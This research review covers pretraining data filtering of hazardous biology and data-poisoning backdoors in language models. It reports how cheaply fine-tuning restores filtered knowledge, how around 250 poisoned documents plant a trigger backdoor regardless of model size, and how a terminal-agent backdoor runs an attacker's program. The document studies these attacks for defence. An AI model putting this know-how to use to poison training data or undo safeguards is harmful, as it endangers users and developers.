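Chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drop. The four filtered models come from two separate pretraining runs and four midtraining runs, and all scored between 34% and 37% on the robust questions. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests probably doesn't explain it either. When the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 other multiple-choice documents, both gained roughly two points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same.

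Neither filter clearly harmed performance on the general benchmarks. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and hardly at all with the weak one. The weak filter's average was higher almost entirely because the score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, rose from 47% to 54%. Removing virology papers probably did not cause that rise, so a single run's score on a benchmark like this one can evidently move by several points for unrelated reasons. These tests could therefore miss a small loss of ability.

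### Training the knowledge back in

A post-training safeguard can produce similar scores at far lower cost. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small add-on components to change the model's internal activity on hazardous text. The new activity is unrelated to the old, while activity on harmless text stays the same. One version also included an adversary during training that disturbed the model's internal activity to recover the unwanted knowledge. Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on fill-in questions.

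The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, two passes over a set of dual-use biology papers. The test was demanding because the set included the papers from which the specialists had drawn WMDP-Bio questions. Earlier studies had undone most post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking.

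Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology showed an even clearer contrast, because it quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. This fits the idea that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, while a filtered model would have to learn it.

But learning it takes little data or money. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run takes nearly ten hours on a single H200, a successor to the H100, and costs about $50.

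O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very much, but argue that an attacker would struggle to get good data. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting suitable fine-tuning text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The $200,000 is a loose guide, because it also paid for writing the questions, and the papers in the fine-tuning set were already published. The argument is stronger for truly dangerous material, which is less likely to be in public papers. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to how much a model learns from it, so the full cost of undoing the filter is unknown, though computing time is only a small part of it.

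### Answers in the prompt, and false biology

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. To test this, the researchers had a commercial model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with reading hazardous text, so the models that combined filtering with circuit breaking resisted both this attack and fine-tuning. None of the models resisted fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

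How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on how much the model helps an attacker. If the attacker has to find the right paper first, the model can only help them understand it, and a weak model would help little. A model that can search the literature and reason over many papers could help much more, but the experiment did not test such models. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could also make use of the same weakness, by giving vetted researchers access to a database of dual-use papers and withholding it from everyone else.

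The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology. They had a commercial model rewrite the dual-use papers in two ways. One version contained subtle errors that a layperson would miss, and the other replaced the content with jumbled school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. Fine-tuning attacks worked slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but on other measures the false documents often raised the model's score.

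O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the incorrect biology text made the model familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better. They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced inconsistent errors, so the model had no coherent false belief to learn. Another team had succeeded with invented documents in an earlier proof of concept, so the failure may be due to how O'Brien and colleagues made theirs.

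### Facts and dispositions

These results seem to conflict with the finding that removing toxic text can make a model easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works on precise scientific facts because they appear in few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts. In their account, a model can still pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from ordinary text because neither takes special knowledge.

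To check this, they attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had trained with and without harmful web text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. This fits the proposal, though these models also had a quarter of the parameters and different training data, so the type of content was not the only difference.

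Filtering can fail even for facts. In the Tsinghua group's artificial world of drugs and effects, small models inferred the deleted statements from the ones that remained. Filtering should work best on facts that other text doesn't imply, but no one has measured how much of hazardous biology consists of such facts.

### What the runs and the filter cost

Each full training run took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP (8.32ND, mainly because of the repeated forward pass) and 15,632 H100-hours. The $476,000 contract covered all the pretraining runs. The list of released models implies four pretraining runs and eight midtraining runs, which would take about 68,000 H100-hours at the published speed. That works out to about $7 an hour, more than twice the $3.03 rental price quoted earlier. The contract probably also covered abandoned runs, tests or idle machines, or the rate was high.

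The filter's compute use looks very different in FLOP than in GPU-hours. The most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier in both stages, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the 0.83% of a training run mentioned earlier. About two-thirds of that was used by large models to write and label examples for the classifier. At the speed of the training runs, the full 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP would take about 130 H100-hours, and running the finished classifier over the flagged documents would take fewer than 40, but the filtering job occupied 2,880 GPU-hours.

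The gap is probably due in part to the keyword search, which left the GPUs idle, and in part to the classifier, since a small model reading text in pieces rarely uses a large chip at full speed. A well-organised pipeline might therefore get close to 0.83%, while a team renting whole machines in the same way would pay for something closer to 18%.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document to remove a few words also removes the unrelated text around them. For example, if a travel diary contains the sentence "My uncle's angina flared up on the ferry to Oban," a document filter must either keep the medical detail or delete the whole diary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead.

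The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of educational web text. Models this small learn too little about weapons to measure a filter's effect, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They wanted the models to retain knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They picked out about 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They accepted weaker evidence for neighbouring tokens so that the labels covered phrases as well as single words. Running the autoencoder over a whole training corpus would take too much compute, so they used these labels to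 train a much smaller classifier.

They then tried loss masking and removal. With loss masking, "angina" stays in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal masks the loss too, and also replaces the word with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both methods preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

The main measure is a compute slowdown. Let C be the compute used to train a filtered model, and let C₀ be the compute that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Then

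slowdown = C / C₀.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Compute grows with the square of model size under Chinchilla-optimal training, so a 30-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. The exact number is uncertain, but token removal clearly has a large advantage over document filtering.

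Token filtering's advantage over document filtering looks smaller on medical exams. Both methods left the largest models near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though the token-filtered models did worse on some tests. Token filtering made free-form answers to health questions about ten times less correct, as graded by another language model, while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering also slightly lowered performance on biology, but not on more distant subjects.

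Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After brief training on refusals, models trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused medical questions and ordinary requests at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily recognise a filtered subject because its words are unfamiliar, whereas toxic text uses ordinary words in a different way. This would help explain why removing toxic text has the opposite effect.

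Their method depends on good labels. Randomly flipping a small share of them made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text compensated for poor labels, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

### Does the protection grow with the model?

Whether filtering opens a wider gap in larger models is a separate question from whether the gap becomes harder to close.

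The evidence is fairly consistent that filtering holds larger models back more. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size, whether they filtered whole documents or individual tokens. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained these models with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones improved much faster on viral proteins than the filtered ones, while performance on other proteins stayed about equal. Most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, though, so the filter's protection was uneven.

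Resistance to fine-tuning is harder to compare, because the studies define recovery differently.

| Study and model size | What had to recover | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Answers to biology questions | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | Roughly 1 billion tokens, $47 to $79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, 1 billion, filtering only | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
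| The same, with active suppression | Prediction of medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |

A model can't learn much medicine from a hundred thousand tokens, which is about the length of a novel, but it can learn what medical papers sound like, and that is probably enough to improve its predictions. Prediction error is therefore a poor measure of how long a model stays ignorant of facts, and the low figure from Glarou and Jaggi doesn't contradict the finding that biology answers took hundreds of millions of tokens to restore.

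Rathi and Radford also measured recovery by prediction error. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained on filtered documents needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many as the RMU models. The order-of-magnitude advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering may therefore depend on their measure, their much longer training or the safeguards they compared it with.

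The two studies also found opposite trends with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more as a share of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. If the amount of fine-tuning needed stays the same while the training text grows, the share falls, so this difference in design may explain at least part of the disagreement.

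Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This suppression method adds only about 2% to the number of steps. It multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 3 at 113 million parameters and by 20 at 1 billion, with little change in general prediction. The trend is large but not strictly controlled, because the largest model used a gentler setting than the others. Even so, fine-tuning on 2 million tokens is a trivial expense, and the method has not been tested on biosecurity questions.

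Developers can also let a model learn the subject but confine that knowledge to parameters they can delete afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on biology in a model trained on Wikipedia. At the same general performance, the method removed more biology knowledge than two document filters did, but it needed more compute to reach that performance. One training run could provide a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

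All these trends come from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trends could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a small number of examples in its prompt.

### What developers have disclosed

Several companies have said that they filter hazardous text from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how well their filters worked.

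In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on text from which a classifier had removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered text came from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless ability.

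The headline figure is a 33% reduction, which measures the fall against the model's advantage over random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 46% of the advantage on the full WMDP-Bio test. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and models differ, but they suggest effects of similar size. More than half of the advantage remained in both cases, and part of what remained presumably came from the test's shortcuts.

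Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. They compared several classifier designs on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored best, ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used it to recheck what the small model flagged. In pretraining, this combination slightly raised the WMDP score, and the small model alone worked better. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents.

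The account describes the model's size only as "medium" and omits the compute and the amount of text removed. It also leaves tests of resistance to fine-tuning for future work. This gap matters less for a company that keeps its parameters private, but it means the study can't confirm the main advantage claimed for filtering.

OpenAI filtered the training data of a much larger model that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused the weapons-related filters it had built for GPT-4o, with particular attention to biosecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Neither document gives the share of text removed or compares the model with an unfiltered one. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, about 134 times as many as one of O'Brien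 and colleagues' runs, so the cost of training an unfiltered version is an obvious obstacle to that comparison.

OpenAI attacked the finished gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology. Its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" biological capability. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model already performed nearly as well. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, we can't separate the filter's effect from the limits of the model's general ability.

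## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor as models grow?

A filter for hazardous text always misses some documents, which matters more if a model can learn something from only a few. Poisoning experiments measure how many documents an attacker needs to add a behaviour to a model. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which makes the model do something its developer never intended when a chosen trigger phrase appears in its input, but otherwise lets it act normally. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

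Earlier researchers usually measured the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. This seems natural because training minimises an average. If poison makes up a share ε of the text, the loss is

L = (1 − ε)·L_clean + ε·L_poison

and a smaller ε gives the poison less weight. On this view large models are safer, since developers train them on more text and an attacker has to supply more poison to keep up. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus must get 10 billion tokens into it. At 1,680 tokens per document, the average length in the main experiment below, that is about six million documents.

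### Backdoors from 0.1% of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison placed only in the pretraining data could affect a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million, 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on clean data. They tested each of four attacks on a separate set of models.

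- Denial of service makes the model write gibberish when the trigger appears. After post-training, the poisoned models did this for up to 100% of prompts.
- Context extraction makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain confidential instructions. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten extraction attack.
- Jailbreaking makes the model comply with harmful requests. This attack did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often into incoherent text, but a safety classifier found no consistent rise in harmful ones.
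- Belief manipulation needs no trigger. It makes the model prefer one company's product to another's, or get a factual comparison wrong, for every user. The poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still worked. They used denial of service, their most effective attack, and lowered the rate tenfold at a time from 0.1% to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001%.

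They considered even 0.1% realistic. An earlier estimate was that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the corpus they used, so an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of the training data through a single website.

But their experiment can't show whether the attack needs a fixed percentage of the corpus or a fixed number of tokens, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a fixed percentage would require 100 million poisoned tokens, while a fixed number would still require only one million. The fixed corpus also gave the smallest model about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, whereas developers normally train larger models on more text.

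### Separating number from percentage

To examine this distinction, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of clean text grew with the model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, using the same three counts at every model size. These models, plus versions of the two smallest sizes trained on half and double the text, make up the 72 mentioned earlier.

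The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models on standard data, the shares were

420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The same calculation for every size and number of documents gives the table below, which shows poisoned tokens per million tokens of training text.

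| Model size | Training tokens | 100 documents | 250 documents | 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 | 21 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Did the backdoor work? | | No | Yes | Yes |

The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, predicts whether each attack in the table succeeded. Poisoning 14 tokens per million failed in the smallest model, while 1.6 per million was enough in the largest.

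The results can't be explained only by large models needing a smaller percentage of poison than small ones. The runs with half and double the data changed the percentage without changing the model, and at each of two model sizes, the higher percentage failed while the lower one worked. With 600 million parameters, 100 documents in 6 billion tokens (28 per million) failed, and 250 documents in 24 billion tokens (17.5 per million) worked. With 2 billion parameters, 8.4 per million failed and 5.3 per million worked.

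### How the backdoor develops during training

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ … p_T, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T).

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The researchers considered a rise of more than 50 a sign of noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Without the trigger, the continuations stayed normal.

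The backdoor appears rather suddenly. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves of the rise during training. With 500 documents, all four standard models show almost no effect for the first fifth of training, climb steeply before the halfway point, and finish with rises of roughly 355 to 460. With 250 documents, the climb comes later and varies more between model sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model starts climbing after about 45% of training. The two largest start after 55% to 60% and finish between 400 and 500, while the smallest, with 600 million parameters, starts only after about 75% and finishes at about 240.

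The curves line up better when plotted against the number of poisoned documents the model has trained on so far. For the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, the steep climb begins after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contains 250 or 500. The runs with 500 have half as much clean text between poisoned documents, and this makes almost no difference. This is a useful check on the main result because it varies the density of poison while holding model size and corpus fixed.

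The climb also begins just above 100 documents, the number that failed. So 250 is probably well above the minimum for the larger models, although we can't be sure from the curves, because a model halfway through a 250-document run has seen 125 documents while its learning rate is still high, whereas a run with only 125 documents in total would reach the last of them after the learning rate had fallen.

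### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is cheap enough for researchers to vary the amount of clean data much more widely. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers summarised the runs with a fitted formula for the attack success rate (ASR), where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

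ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Each extra poisoned example multiplies the exponent on n by 0.86, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. For a fixed success rate, the number needed grows roughly as log log n, which is extremely slow. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds

ln(ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1,000) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this describes the range they tested and may not hold outside it.

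In the Llama runs, most of the added clean data was harmless instructions. There was always one refused harmful request, which directly contrasts with the poison, for each poisoned example. More refusals might have made the attack harder. In a second experiment that partly addresses this, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using clean examples that were questions and answers in the same form as the poisoned ones. The backdoor's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

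The amount of clean data had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed, but the learning rate had a much larger one. In runs with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### Why doesn't clean text dilute the poison?

Souly and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Larger models train on more clean text, which could weaken the poison, but they also learn more from each example. If the two effects were about equally strong, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay roughly constant.

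The runs at a fixed model size suggest that both effects are weak for this backdoor. In a 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model was trained on half the standard amount of data, the standard amount or double. If dilution were strong and only the growth of the model cancelled it, quadrupling the clean text should have made the attack clearly harder. There could still be a small dilution effect, since a factor of four isn't much and the curves are noisy.

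A simpler explanation is that clean text contains almost no examples of what follows the trigger. Training pushes a model towards the right prediction separately for each context it can distinguish. Because the trigger is rare, nearly all the examples of what comes after it are poisoned, and more clean text about cookery or tax law doesn't add counterexamples. The share ε still determines how much the poison contributes to the average loss, but even a tiny share leaves gibberish as the best prediction after the trigger. Whether the model learns the rule then depends on how many poisoned examples it trains on.

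Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a small poisoned set alone sometimes failed to produce a backdoor, while the same poisoned examples worked reliably when mixed with clean ones from the same task. Clean examples that look the same except for the trigger make it clear which feature the unusual behaviour depends on, which is hard to tell from poisoned examples alone. The result comes from fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining, where the text is much more varied.

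If this explanation is right, percentages should still matter when poison and clean text disagree about the same contexts. The closest evidence comes from poison that damages a model's general quality without using a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean language models on equal numbers of tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate:

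Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are fitted constants that changed with model size and the length of training. So the damage shrank smoothly as the share fell, with no sudden onset like the one for backdoors. Each pair of models had the same token budget, though, so a higher share of poison also meant more of it, and the power law alone can't rule out an effect of number.

Belief manipulation would test the explanation better, because a model's training text already contains many claims about, for example, which printer is more reliable, and an attacker has to outweigh them. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack only with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and Souly and colleagues did not test it. A constant number of poisoned documents may therefore be enough to plant backdoors with rare triggers but not to change what a model says about a familiar subject.

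Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation that starts from how networks learn features. They studied a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker poisons a fraction π of one class of training examples by adding a trigger of strength α, which measures how far the trigger shifts an input, and changing their labels. If the classifier can only reweight fixed features, success depends on πα². If it can also learn a new feature, it develops a detector for the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴. Holding each product constant gives the trigger strength the attacker needs:

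α ∝ π^(−1/2) with fixed features

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with learned features.

Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. Experiments with small image datasets showed the same separation.

This makes it less surprising that tiny fractions of poison work, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. The formulas still depend on the fraction, which fell by a factor of about 22 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. Even with learned features, that drop would require a trigger 2.2 times as strong, but the trigger stayed the same. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in it. A rare phrase may already be such a strong trigger that a factor of two hardly matters,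 but the theory doesn't show this.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

The main experiment tested only three numbers of poisoned documents. Its results show only that the minimum needed at each model size is more than 100 and at most 250, so the minimum could have more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest without the experiment detecting it.

It's possible to put a rough limit on this hidden growth. Suppose the number of documents needed grows as D^a, where D is the number of training tokens. Between the standard runs of the smallest and largest models, D grew by a factor of 21.7. The minimum could have grown by a factor of 2.5 at most, so

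a ≤ ln 2.5 ÷ ln 21.7 ≈ 0.3.

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 38 times as large as the biggest one tested. If growth continued at that upper limit, the attack would need about 750 documents instead of 250. If the attack needed a fixed percentage of the corpus, starting from 250 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model, it would take about 9,600. So even with the evidence read pessimistically for the attacker, the number would stay small, at about 750, provided nothing else changes over that range. The training curves also show no sign of growth, since the larger models started producing gibberish after slightly fewer poisoned documents than the smallest one did.

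The assumption that nothing else changes may not hold. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will continue as models get larger. Commercial models are also trained for much longer than even the runs with double the data. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, and in the fine-tuning runs, lower learning rates raised the number of poisoned examples needed. The four model sizes tested don't show a problem of this kind, but the largest had 13 billion parameters.

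It is also unclear whether the quantity that stays constant is the number of documents, tokens or separate updates. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were all of similar length, so the number of documents and the number of tokens rose together. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with a threshold in tokens. Their backdoor clearly survived with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, while Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 and worked with 420,000. The agreement is loose, since the documents differed and Zhang and colleagues tested after post-training. In the resumed Pythia runs, packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective, so Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of separate updates matters. In a full pretraining run with 250 scattered documents, nearly every document falls in a different batch, so the number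 of poisoned updates is almost the same as the number of poisoned documents.

The distinction may matter less to an attacker than getting any text into the training data. Anthropic argues that access was already the main obstacle, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The models were also certain to train on the 250 documents, while a real attacker's pages would first have to get through the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues note that filters for improbable text might catch gibberish, but they expect the poison for context extraction and belief manipulation to get past most filters because it is ordinary English.

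### What gibberish can't tell us

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because it is easy to recognize in a base model and they could measure it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that bypasses refusals becomes visible only after safety training, because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse and may continue a harmful prompt with harmful text whether or not anyone has poisoned it. To test for that kind of backdoor, the researchers would have had to post-train every model first.

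This behaviour is also very easy to learn, because the model only has to stop writing coherent text, not carry out a task. The only harm is that the model becomes useless when the trigger appears. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says backdoors can even make models leak sensitive data. That is true of backdoors in general, but the 250-document result doesn't show how many documents it would take to plant one that leaks data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection, and adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than leading commercial models.

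Other behaviours can require far more poison. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking attack used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, and still didn't survive post-training. Post-training may have removed a backdoor that the model had learned, so this result doesn't show how much poison it takes to plant one. Still, the small amount that makes a base model produce gibberish can't be used to estimate how much is needed to make a finished assistant comply with harmful requests.

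A fine-tuning study separates the two questions more clearly. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent, a model that can use software tools, issue a hidden tool call. Its 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the attack worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

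The number of poisoned examples therefore again predicted success better than their percentage, but it took at least eight times the 50 to 90 examples that were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. The models, training settings and success thresholds also differed, so the difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap. *SilentCall* is also a weaker test of dilution than the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, because it varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

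No comparable pretraining experiment has tested a backdoor that triggers a harmful action. The closest is the remote-command backdoor of Hu and colleagues, which worked more often in larger models, but they trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens and again set the amount of poison as a percentage of the data. To find out whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for such a backdoor, researchers would have to use the design that Souly and colleagues used for gibberish, with clean data that grows with the model and post-training for every run.

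## Does poison from pretraining survive later training, and does model size help or hurt?

The effect of poison introduced halfway through pretraining has to survive training on the remaining clean text, and then post-training. A larger model could retain more or less of that effect, because it learns more from each document, whether poisoned or clean.

### How quickly does clean training wear a backdoor away?

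Souly and colleagues studied this in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on the 
density of poison in the poisoned batches and how often those batches appeared. They tried only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule from them. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

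In another run, they planted the backdoor just before the end of Pythia's training, using five fully poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would remove only as much as going from 10 to 100 did. At that rate, ordinary text would take a very long time to remove the backdoor. However, the learning rate was near its lowest, which probably slows forgetting as well as learning. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched languages for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which makes testers less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

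Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour works much faster. Two thousand examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in Pythia almost to zero within 250 steps. In a GPT-3.5 Turbo model given the same backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't write examples like these. But ordinary safety training targets compliance with harmful requests about as directly, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking backdoor disappeared in post-training while their gibberish one survived. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training.

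### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text each, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The post-training data was all clean and consisted of about 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,400 preference pairs, and 200 terminal tasks for reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that runs the attacker's program on the user's machine.

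The study compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string that the attacker must get in front of the agent and ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request. It also compared poison that showed the behaviour in sample conversations with poison that stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose. Training each combination at three model sizes with three seeds produced 36 poisoned models, plus one clean model per size. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens. The prose design with the ordinary trigger worked best by far.

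| Model size | Training tokens per parameter | At least one success in 32 tries (range over seeds) | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |

The headline measure gives the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them contains the malicious command. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

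1 − (1 − p)³².

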